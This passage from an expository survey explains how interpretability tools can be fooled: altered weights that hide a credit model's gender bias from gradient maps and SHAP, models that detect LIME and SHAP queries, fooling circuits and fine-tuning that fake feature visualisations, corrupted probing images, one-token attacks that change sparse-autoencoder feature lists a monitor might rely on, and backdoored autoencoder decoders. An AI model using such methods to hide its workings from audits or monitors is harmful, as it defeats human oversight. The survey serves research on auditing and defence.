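The left-hand side equals zero, so adding any multiple of it to the score leaves the score unchanged. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times this expression, which changes the weights on gender, income and tax from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The table compares the two models for a woman with a scaled income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by her value for that feature, which is also what the gradient-times-input method reports.

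| | Gender | Income | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's data | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Original contributions | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Share of the explanation | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Altered contributions | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |
| Share of the explanation | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 100% |

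Both models give her a score of −0.85, which means a 30% chance of approval. A man with the same income and tax would score 0.95 under either model, which means a 72% chance. The discrimination hasn't changed, but gender's share of the explanation has fallen from 94.7% to 0.2%.

Gender still contributes −0.9 in the altered model. It looks negligible only because explanations usually show relative importance, and the two financial contributions are far larger. Those two contributions cancel almost exactly, which a careful reader of the raw numbers might notice. An auditor with query access to the model could check more easily by changing only the woman's gender, which raises her score by 1.8 in both versions.

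A different extra column could reduce gender's weight to zero. Suppose the application form also asks for a title, coded 1 for "Mr" and −1 for "Ms", and that the title always matches the recorded gender. Then title − gender = 0 for every applicant, and adding 0.9 times this expression to the model moves the weight of 0.9 from gender to title. Anyone who saw the title column would recognise the substitution, but a model with hundreds of columns may contain combinations of columns that predict gender just as well and look harmless.

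### Why agreement on the data leaves the explanation open

The bank could change the weights because the applicants don't fill the space of possible inputs. The three columns could hold any combination of gender, income and tax, but the real combinations all lie on the flat surface where tax is 40% of income. Researchers call such a surface the data manifold. It may be curved and usually has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Someone who sees only decisions about real applicants can learn how the model's score changes along the surface, but not how it would change away from it.

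Anders and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose that the data lie on a smooth surface *S* with *d* dimensions, inside an input space with *D* dimensions. Take any model *f* with bounded gradients and any target map *t*, and scale the explanation scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then there is another model *f*′ such that, for every input *x* on *S*,

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) and (1/*D*) ‖*g*(*f*′, *x*) − *t*(*x*)‖² ≤ *d*/*D*.

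In words, *f*′ makes the same predictions as *f* on all real data, and the average squared difference between the explanation of *f*′ and the target is at most *d*/*D*. The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one form of LRP. The proof for the plain gradient is as follows.

1. Around a point on the surface, choose coordinates so that the first *d* run along the surface and the other *D* − *d*, written *u*ᵢ, measure distance away from it.
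2. Define *f*′ as the original output plus the sum of *t*ᵢ*u*ᵢ over all the directions that lead away from the surface. On the surface every *u*ᵢ is zero, so the output is unchanged. The slope in direction *i*, however, is now exactly *t*ᵢ.
3. A curved surface needs many such local definitions. Blend them with smooth weights that always add up to one. Since the definitions agree on the surface, the blend has the right outputs and slopes there too.
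4. Count the errors. The *D* − *d* directions away from the surface match the target exactly. In each of the *d* directions along it, the two scores differ by at most 1, so the squared error is at most 1. The total is at most *d*, and dividing by *D* gives the average.

For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, *D* is 150,528. If *d* is 40, the bound is 40/150,528, or about 0.00027. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.016 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so the manipulator can choose the explanation almost freely.

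The bound is less informative when the target map highlights only a few pixels. A map with 160 entries of 0.5 and zeros everywhere else has an average squared size of exactly 40/150,528, so a blank map would also satisfy the bound. The bound is useless for the bank, where *d*/*D* is 2/3. The bank has only one free direction and has to make the slope in that direction much steeper than the others. The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that a developer can train a network to compute it.

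Anders and colleagues trained a second network to match an image classifier's outputs while producing an explanation map shaped like the number 42 for every image. They tested this on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The maps kept this shape on test images not used in training. The plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients all gave misleading explanations for a single manipulated network.

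### Do real data lie on a thin surface?

The theorem depends on the data having far fewer dimensions than the input space. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of several image collections by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours around each image grows with distance. Doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours for points spread along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power *d* in *d* dimensions. For ImageNet, their estimates ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used, and the 40 in the calculation above comes from this range. For CIFAR-10, the estimates were between 13 and 26.

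Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten adjustable settings, and the estimates came out near ten. They caution that nobody knows the true dimension of natural images, or whether natural images meet the method's assumptions. Large errors would hardly matter here, though, because the theorem's bound would be only about 0.01 even if ImageNet had 1,500 dimensions.

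More seriously, real data may lie only close to a surface, not exactly on it. Pope and colleagues cite considerable evidence that natural images lie on or near such a surface, but they call the idea controversial. Sensor noise in photographs and errors in tables can move data off the surface. Suppose a clerk enters the woman's tax as 0.198 instead of 0.2. The original model ignores tax, so her chance of approval stays at 30%. In the altered model, her score rises by 2, which raises her chance to 76%.

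A bank that wanted to avoid such accidents would have to hide its use of gender less thoroughly. If it added 10 times the zero expression instead of 1,000 times, the clerk's mistake would change the score by only 0.02, but gender would make up 6% of the gradient instead of less than 0.1%. The further real data are from the surface, the less freely a developer can distort the explanations without changing decisions. With images, the developer has thousands of free directions and doesn't need such steep slopes in any of them. This is consistent with the small loss of accuracy in the experiments of Anders and colleagues.

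Anders and colleagues propose a defence based on this account. If the manipulation is in the part of the gradient that points away from the surface, one can remove that part before drawing the map.

### How LIME and SHAP query a model

LIME and SHAP don't use the gradient, so discarding part of it doesn't help with them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which takes the following steps.

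1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and describe it by a list *z*′ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present.
2. Make altered copies by switching off random parts. For an image this means greying out patches. For a table, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes, it means replacing some values with random draws or with reference values.
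3. Run the model *f* on every altered copy *z*.
4. Give each copy a weight π(*z*), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the linear formula that best predicts the model's outputs, using only a few of the parts.

The last step chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z*′]².

These coefficients are the explanation. LIME can reveal a lot about a model that nobody has tampered with. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which happened to appear almost only in the atheism examples.

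Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. Let *v*(*A*) be the output one would expect knowing only the features in the set *A*. With *n* features in total, the score of feature *i* is

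φᵢ = Σ [|*A*|! (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*A*)],

where the sum covers every set *A* that doesn't contain *i*. This is the change in the expected output when one learns feature *i*, averaged over all the orders in which one could learn the features. Twenty features already form more than a million sets, so Kernel SHAP, the most general version, queries the model on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does.

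Calculating *v*(*A*) is difficult because most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*A*) using the values that the missing features could realistically take given the known ones. They also offer a practical shortcut that treats the features as independent and fills the gaps with values from other people's records. In the bank's case, this combines one person's income with another's tax, and most of the resulting applicants could not exist under a flat tax.

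The trick that works on the gradient also works on SHAP when SHAP uses the shortcut. Suppose that there are equal numbers of men and women, and that the average applicant has an income of 0.3 and pays 0.12 in tax. For a linear model, the shortcut scores each feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and the average. The woman's scores for gender, income and tax are (−0.9, 0.02, 0) in the original model and (−0.9, 80.02, −80) in the altered one. In both models the scores add up to −0.88, the difference between the model's output for her and its average output, but in the altered model gender makes up less than 1% of the scores' total absolute size.

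Honest developers can run into this problem too. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming features are independent may give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. In an experiment in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), changing models only where data are sparse still drastically changed the scores computed under this assumption.

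### A model that behaves differently under explanation

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can exploit these unrealistic queries without changing its slopes on real data. They plotted COMPAS records and LIME's altered copies of them in two dimensions, and the copies were distributed very differently from the records, so a program can learn to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues therefore built models that made discriminatory predictions on inputs resembling real cases and followed a harmless rule on inputs resembling queries. LIME and SHAP then mostly described the harmless rule.

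They tested these models on three datasets. In COMPAS, the biased rule assigned defendants to high or low risk by race alone. In Communities and Crime, which covers violent crime in American communities, it used the percentage of white residents, and in German Credit it used the applicant's gender. The harmless rules for the first two datasets used invented columns unrelated to the other columns. For German Credit, the harmless rule used the size of loan payments relative to income.

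LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive column as the most important for an openly biased model, but ranked the harmless rule's columns highest for the disguised models. The disguise worked better against LIME than against SHAP, which still ranked the sensitive column second or third in some explanations. Baniecki and Biecek point out that attacks of this type work on any kind of model, whereas attacks by fine-tuning are specific to neural networks.

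The disguise against SHAP was also imperfect because it changed some decisions about real people. On cases held back for testing, the disguised models made the same decision as the openly biased rule only 75% to 91% of the time, so they too fall short of Noppel's stricter standard.

A developer would also have difficulty hiding the construction from someone who could read the code, because it contains a separate component for recognising queries. The fine-tuned networks of Heo and colleagues have no such component, and their manipulation is spread across weights that nobody can read directly. An auditor who can only send queries can see neither the code nor the weights. Developers of explanation methods have responded by making the altered copies more realistic or, as in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), by taking the data manifold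 into account when computing Shapley values.

### Is the reader at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend gradient maps on the grounds that they describe the model correctly, and the same defence applies to the bank's explanations. If tax stays the same, the altered model responds about 400 times as strongly to income as to gender. LIME and SHAP also accurately summarise how the disguised models of Slack and colleagues respond to the methods' queries. On this view, the two credit models are different functions that agree on today's applicants, so a method that describes functions should describe them differently. The reader would then be making the mistake, by treating a statement about imaginary applicants as an account of real decisions.

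The reply has some merit, because a model's behaviour away from the data may start to matter. Suppose the government cuts the tax rate to 30%. The woman with an income of 0.5 now pays 0.15 in tax. The original model still scores her at −0.85, but the altered one scores her at 49.15 and approves her with near certainty, as it would almost anyone with a similar income. The strange weights on income and tax correctly indicated this danger. An explanation based only on realistic applicants under the old tax rate would not have revealed it.

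But the bank offered the explanation as evidence of how it treats its applicants, and it provides no such evidence. Almost any map is compatible with the same decisions, so a map without gender doesn't make it any less likely that gender determined them. The explanation would be true of someone who paid an impossible amount of tax, but that doesn't help the woman who was rejected. A developer who chooses the weights to encourage the wrong inference is deceiving readers, even though the numbers are accurate.

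One could instead compute explanations only from realistic inputs. If *v*(*A*) uses the values that missing features really take given the known ones, two models that agree on all real data must get the same Shapley values. For the woman, assuming that income doesn't depend on gender, both credit models then get −0.9 for gender and 0.01 each for income and tax, so the bank's trick no longer works. But the explanation now attributes half of income's effect to tax, even though the original model gives tax a weight of zero.

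*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) acknowledges that the realistic version can give importance to features the model doesn't use, and argues that each version suits a different purpose. In the form with a title column, a realistic explanation divides the −0.9 equally between gender and title, whichever one the model uses. That would be enough for an auditor looking for discrimination, since either column reveals it. But an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the form stopped asking for a title needs to know which column the model uses, and real data can't show this as long as the two columns always match.

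Explanations that use unrealistic inputs can distinguish between features that always occur together, but a developer can manipulate these explanations by choosing how the model behaves on those inputs. Explanations that use only realistic inputs avoid this manipulation but can't tell such features apart. Anyone who has the weights of the bank's model can see which column it uses, because each column has exactly one weight. In a deep network, information from the columns passes through many layers, so finding out which column the model uses requires interpreting the features computed in those layers.

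## Can pictures and labels of a model's internal features be manipulated too?

To work out which features a deep network uses, an auditor first needs to know what each feature represents. The evidence is usually a picture that activates the feature strongly, or a short label such as "wolf spider". Experiments on image classifiers and language models have found that this evidence has weaknesses similar to those of attribution maps, although it may seem harder to fake because it comes from inside the network.

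### Computing a feature visualisation

Write *f*(*x*) for the activation of one unit when the network processes the image *x*. A feature visualisation, whether a real photograph or a synthetic image, is chosen to make *f*(*x*) as large as possible. To synthesise one, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + ε∇*f*(*x*ₙ).

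Here ∇*f* is the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and ε is the step size. On its own, this procedure tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that people can't interpret. Many versions therefore build the image from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels. They also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes.

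These refinements make the image easier to read, but nothing in the procedure makes it realistic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The image that maximises this sum is pure white wherever the weight is positive and pure black wherever it is negative, unlike any photograph. Real units are more complicated, but their synthetic visualisations also differ from photographs in ways that a simple program can detect. These visualisations are off-distribution inputs, like many of the queries that LIME and SHAP send, so a developer can choose how the network responds to them without changing its responses to real photographs.

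### A network with false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks of this kind in two ways. The first uses what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose a developer wants a unit that detects feathers to have a doughnut as its visualisation. The circuit takes the activations of two existing units, *F*, which responds to feathers, and *D*, which responds to doughnuts. It adds a small classifier, *E*, that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Three further units compute

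*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*), *C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*), *A* = *B* + *C*,

where *k* is a constant larger than any activation of *D* or *F*.

With *k* = 100, a photograph of a feather might give *F* = 30, *D* = 2 and *E* = 1. Then *B* is 0 and *C* is 30, so *A* is 30, the same as *F*. A synthetic image might give *F* = 5, *D* = 40 and *E* = 0. Then *C* is 0 and *A* is 40, the same as *D*. During visualisation, *A* depends only on *D*, so following the gradient of *A* leads to a picture of a doughnut.

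The circuit works only if *E* can recognise a visualisation at every stage of its construction. Geirhos and colleagues trained the classifier on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, including unfinished ones. It classified 99.49% of held-out test images correctly. It did just as well when they turned off the random shifts and rotations, although the visualisations looked quite different.

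The researchers then added a fooling circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, so that visualising each unit produced another unit's picture. In a variation, they made the visualisations show pictures they had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. The altered network agreed with the original on 98.6% of 5,878 photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

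Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no classifier, because synthetic visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. They added units to another network, ResNet-50. These units stay at zero for every activation level that natural images reach, but dominate at higher levels. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualisation, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

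Both methods leave extra parts in the network that someone inspecting its structure could find. In the fooling circuit, units *D* and *F* also keep their original visualisations. The developer must also know roughly how the auditor will produce the visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether such fraud could become realistic. They present the networks mainly as proof that a unit's visualisation can be independent of its response to photographs.

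### Do ordinary networks have the same problem?

In a fooling circuit, photographs and visualisations take different paths through the network. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of this separation in an unaltered Inception-V1. They used the last layer, where each unit's meaning is known because it corresponds to one class. For ten classes, they compared how photographs and visualisations of the same class activated each layer. A score of 1 meant a visualisation was as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs were to each other, and a score of 0 meant it was no more similar than photographs of other classes were.

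Through about the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0. In these layers, a visualisation for "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Some of this difference might be harmless, since a drawing of a cat shares few textures with a photograph of one but still shows what a cat is. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the early layers, but they argue that a good visualisation should match photographs in the middle layers, where units are supposed to detect parts of objects. They also checked whether any unfamiliar image would fail in the same way. Photographs from outside ImageNet's classes still resembled others of their own class much more than the visualisations resembled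 photographs, except in the last few layers. The test covers only one network and ten classes, though, and a visualisation could pass it and still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the visualisation of a unit that detects grass might be a realistic picture of a cow on grass.

### What can be learned from the strongest image?

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better way of finding the image that activates a unit most would not solve the problem. Their setting gives the user more than a normal visualisation does: the image that activates the unit most, the image that activates it least, and both activation values. The user then has to predict the unit's activation for other images, using any rule they like.

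A user who always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule guarantees a smaller error if the user knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another unit with exactly the same visualisations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. Knowing that the network was trained to minimise its average error doesn't improve this guarantee. According to a second theorem, the user can't even reliably predict whether an activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

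A pair of linear units with two-pixel images shows why:

*u* = 0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1, *v* = 0.1*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ + 0.9.

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (0), and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. Their visualisations are therefore identical, but *u* responds mainly to the first pixel and *v* mainly to the second. For example, if both pixels are white, *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.1.

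Of the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and linear functions of a single number always let a user predict a unit's activation exactly from the images that activate it most and least. A user who knows that the activation changes slowly enough as the image changes can at least predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum. A typical unit in an image network meets neither condition.

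These worst-case results show that misleading units exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people used visualisations to pick which of two photographs strongly activated a unit, and did better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because a reader's guesses may be right for many of the units that training produces. But the reader cannot know in advance which units those are. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit and other evidence to confirm them.

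### Hiding the false picture in the weights

Like the disguised models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP, the fooling circuit has a separate component for recognising artificial inputs. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) removed the need for that component by fine-tuning existing networks without changing their structure.

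Their method exploits the fact that synthesis starts from noise of a known kind. They choose a target picture, *t*, and train the unit so that its activation along the route from the noise to the target is

*f*(*x*) = *c* − (γ/2)‖*t* − *x*‖²,

where *c* and γ are constants. This is a smooth hill with its peak at the target. Its gradient is γ(*t* − *x*), which points straight at the target from anywhere on the route, so each step of size ε covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. Bareeva and colleagues proved that the synthesis reaches the target under the basic procedure, and found in experiments that the attack also works when the image is randomly shifted and rotated.

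A second part of the training objective preserves the original behaviour by penalising changes in the activations that training images produce, both in the manipulated feature and in the rest of its layer. For large datasets, using between 0.1% and 10% of the images was enough.

In one test, Bareeva and colleagues tried to make the visualisation of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit look like a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The new visualisation contained the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, though it wasn't a copy of the photograph. Stronger manipulation lowered accuracy further and eventually made the visualisation worse too.

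Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest and by 2 to 5 in the widest. A safety argument that relied on small networks resisting this attack would not apply to larger ones.

Bareeva and colleagues also built an example closer to a real audit. They trained a weapon detector on data in which every assault rifle had the label "non-weapon", so the detector let all of them through. Before the manipulation, the visualisation of the model's internal feature for assault rifles showed a rifle, and an auditor who traced the feature's influence could have discovered the fault. Afterwards, it showed a penguin. The feature still separated assault rifles from other images with an AUC of 1.00, and the detector still classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon. It recognised 98.0% of other weapons,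 down from 99.3%.

The true concept was still easy to find in photographs. For both the rifle and the spider features, the nine photographs with the highest activations showed mostly the same kind of object before and after the attack. After the attack, about 91 of the rifle feature's top 100 images were also in its original top 100, and none of the 100 showed a penguin. The spider feature kept about 72 of its original top 100, but the photograph that activated it most showed a Dalmatian. An auditor who looked only at that photograph would have been misled, although a wider sample would have shown mostly spiders.

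This check works because the attack is designed to preserve the activations on natural images. The check also requires a collection of photographs that includes the hidden concept. For example, an auditor can't find a feature that detects assault rifles by using photographs that contain none.

### Changing the photographs as well

A manipulator who doesn't preserve those activations can change which photographs rank highest. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) introduced fine-tuning attacks that do this. Their early attacks changed the top photographs but not the synthetic images. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed both at once with a method called ProxPulse, which raises a unit's activation for chosen photographs and for all images within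 a small distance of them. This moves the photographs to the top of the ranking, and the synthesis procedure also climbs towards the high activations around them.

On AlexNet, an older image classifier, they applied this to whole layers. Both kinds of visualisation changed completely, and nearly all the synthetic images in a layer showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0% when they manipulated the fifth layer and to 55.7% when they manipulated the fourth. An auditor would probably notice that hundreds of units had the same picture, but would learn little about any of them.

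It is less clear how inaccurate the new pictures were. Nanfack and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly they activated each unit, then compared the rankings before and after the attack. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the average correlation was 0.75 in the fifth layer, so most of the original ordering survived. In the fourth layer it was −0.28, which suggests that the units themselves had started to respond to different things. Bareeva and colleagues object that fine-tuning attacks that preserve only a network's accuracy may change what the features do as well as what their visualisations show.

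Nanfack and colleagues next studied circuits, the small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of a single unit. To find a circuit, they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to that weight. They averaged the absolute values of these products over groups of weights and kept the groups with the highest averages. They then drew the circuit as a diagram, with a synthetic visualisation for each part.

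The circuits held up fairly well against ProxPulse. In the example examined in detail, at least half of the displayed parts in each earlier layer stayed the same. Pruning all but 30% of the weights removed the false pattern, and the unit's visualisation looked much as it had originally. The manipulation apparently relied on weights that contributed little to the unit's normal function, and pruning removed them.

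A second attack, CircuitBreaker, directly lowers the scores of the groups of weights that originally ranked highest, while preserving the visualisation of the unit that the circuit is supposed to explain. The resulting diagrams contained mostly different parts but still looked plausible, and the network remained about as accurate. Nanfack and colleagues found it harder to manipulate several circuits at once without losing accuracy. They measured success mainly by changes in the scores and pictures, but fine-tuning can also move a computation to different weights, so some of the new diagrams may correctly describe a new mechanism.

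### Changing a label without touching the network

Some tools describe a unit in words. Network Dissection, for example, runs an image classifier on a set of probing images in which people or another program have marked every object. It finds the regions where the unit is most active and gives the unit the label whose marked areas best overlap those regions. The label therefore depends on the probing images as well as the network.

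Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered only the probing images, not the network. Random noise with a typical size of 0.02, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. Carefully chosen changes to fewer than 10% of the images changed the labels of more than 80% of units. One unit's label went from "buses" to "beds". The alterations were too small to see, so an auditor who looked through probing images supplied by a developer would not notice anything wrong.

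### An earlier dispute about language models

A similar argument in language model research began with attention weights, which were tempting as explanations because the model computes them anyway. Barez and colleagues recount a 2019 dispute over whether attention was enough to explain what happens inside a model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found very different sets of attention weights that left predictions almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that choosing weights separately for each input doesn't show that a trained model would produce them. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) then trained models that gave almost no attention to words such as gendered pronouns but still used them in their predictions.

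The arithmetic of attention explains how this is possible. An attention step outputs a weighted sum,

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the attention weights and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are vectors for the words. By the time of this step, earlier layers may have copied information about "she" into the vector for "doctor". If the two vectors are then the same, moving all the weight from "she" to "doctor" doesn't change the output at all. A low attention weight on "she" is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the doctor's gender.

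### How a sparse autoencoder produces its list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the model's activations after this mixing has taken place. Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer. The SAE computes

*z* = φ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ) and *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

The first equation, the encoder, produces one number in *z* for each feature. The function φ sets most of these to zero, for example by keeping only the *k* largest, and the features that remain are active. The second equation, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from them. *W*ₑ and *W*_d are tables of weights, and *b*ₑ and *b*_d are constants that the SAE learns. A common training objective, which *SAGE* (2025) sets out, is to make

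‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the feature activations, which keeps the list short. λ sets the balance between them. The objective doesn't mention the labels. It also doesn't reward the SAE for giving similar lists to similar inputs.

The cut-off that keeps the list short can make it unstable. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If the third score rises by just 0.02, that feature replaces the second one, and half the list has changed.

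### Changing the list with one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much small changes to a text could alter the list. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and SAEs with up to about 131,000 features. The texts came from four datasets, which covered harmful and harmless requests, business and sports news, positive and negative film reviews, and the arts and sciences. Most texts were 5 to 30 tokens long, and each altered text differed from the original by a single token (a word or part of a word).

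Li and colleagues tried either to make the whole list as different as possible from the original or to make it resemble the list for an unrelated text. In other tests, they tried to switch a single chosen feature on or off. They scored whole lists by the share of active features that two texts had in common, and averaged the results over changes at every position in the text.

In tests with harmful requests on the larger Gemma model, an altered text shared only about 20% to 30% of its active features with the original. Its overlap with an unrelated harmless text, which started below 30%, nearly doubled. Li and colleagues could manipulate more than 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. They also switched off several features with clear and consistent labels. They consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the features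 that the original text activated least. Many of these were probably dead features, which no input activates.

The other models and datasets showed similar trends. An altered text that worked on one model also changed other models' lists, although less strongly.

Some instability appeared without any attempt to cause it. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, the new list shared between 66% and 73% of its features with the original. None of the selected single features switched on or off. The overlap score counts a near-tie like the one above the same as a large change, so this test may exaggerate the meaningful change. Still, the list isn't stable enough to treat every feature in it as a fact about the text's meaning.

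### Did the model's own activations change?

Li and colleagues argue that the altered word did not substantially change the model's activations. If it had, these results would be less worrying, because the change in the SAE's output would then reflect a real difference. Their main evidence is from probes they trained to detect one broad property in each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts, and the share of cases they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points on the altered ones. Li and colleagues also had the models summarise the texts, and the summaries rarely reflected the added token.

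This is good evidence that the broad property survived, but it doesn't show that the activations as a whole barely changed. A probe reads one property from thousands of numbers, and those numbers may change in ways that don't affect that property. A new word in a ten-word sentence should change some of them. Part of the change in the SAE's list may therefore have accurately reflected a change in the activations, just as the gradients at two nearly identical images can differ while each accurately describes the model at its own image.

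A monitor relying on particular SAE features could have missed that a request was harmful, because the SAE's list of features had changed so much. The activations still contained that information, since the probes could find it. This doesn't show that probes are safer in general, because Li and colleagues chose the altered texts to change the SAE's list, not to fool the probes.

Later studies of SAEs have mostly addressed different questions. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines what happens when an SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* replaces the original activations *h* in a running model. Hostile inputs designed for the original model then worked less well, especially when the SAE kept few features. That result concerns the model's outputs, so an SAE could make a model harder to attack and still produce unstable lists.

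*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses the same substitution to judge when an SAE can stand in for the model. If the model's outputs stay the same, the reconstruction has kept the information the later layers need. But the labels could still be wrong, because they aren't used in the calculation.

### Tampering with the SAE itself

Auditors and developers often use SAEs that someone else trained and published. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that such an SAE can introduce a hidden behaviour into an unaltered model. They changed only the decoder and left the encoder as it was, so any given activations still produced exactly the same list of features. But the altered decoder reconstructed those activations differently, which changed what the model did next.

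They tested this on Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With the altered SAE in place, the models added a harmless, unrequested line to the code they wrote. In a second version, the models were meant to add the line only when the prompt mentioned a particular year. Success varied between models and layers, especially for the second version, but the alteration sometimes had strong effects while only slightly changing several standard measures of SAE quality.

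The attack works only if someone feeds the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, as developers do when they use an SAE to steer behaviour. An auditor who only reads the features doesn't affect the model. The experiment also shows that checking which inputs activate a feature doesn't confirm what the feature does to the model, or vice versa. A label usually describes the activating inputs, which depend on the encoder, while the feature's effect on the model depends on the decoder.

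Labels can also become wrong without any tampering. Ahlers and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning can give existing SAE features a new role in a model. If a developer updates a model but keeps the old SAE, its labels may no longer be accurate.

### What each result requires

The experiments need very different kinds of access:

| Finding | What has to change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
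| Fooling circuit and silent units | The network's structure and weights | Almost all predictions on natural images |
| Gradient Slingshots | The network's weights | Most activations on natural images |
| ProxPulse and CircuitBreaker | The network's weights | Accuracy, to within about one percentage point |
| False labels for image units | The probing images | The whole network |
| Altered SAE lists | One token of the input | The model, the SAE and usually the property a probe detects |
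| Backdoored SAE | The SAE's decoder | The model and the SAE's encoder |
| Visualisations processed unlike photographs | Nothing | Everything |

Only someone who controls the network can alter its weights, so the first three findings mainly matter when an auditor doesn't trust the developer. Altering an SAE's list requires much less access, because any user can choose the words of a prompt. Finding the right word is harder without a copy of the model and its SAE, but a copy of a different model may help, since the method partly succeeded across models. The false labels and the backdoored SAE depend on materials that an auditor may accept from others without much thought.

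The problem in the last finding can arise without anyone manipulating anything, and so can the changes that a synonym causes in an SAE's list. Honest developers face these problems even with full access to their own models.

The experiments that altered weights all used image networks, and those on SAEs left the language model's weights alone. So they don't show how easily training could change a language model to make its SAE features look harmless. Bareeva and colleagues found that larger networks were easier to manipulate, which is a reason not to assume this would be difficult.

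## Which defences work, and against whom?

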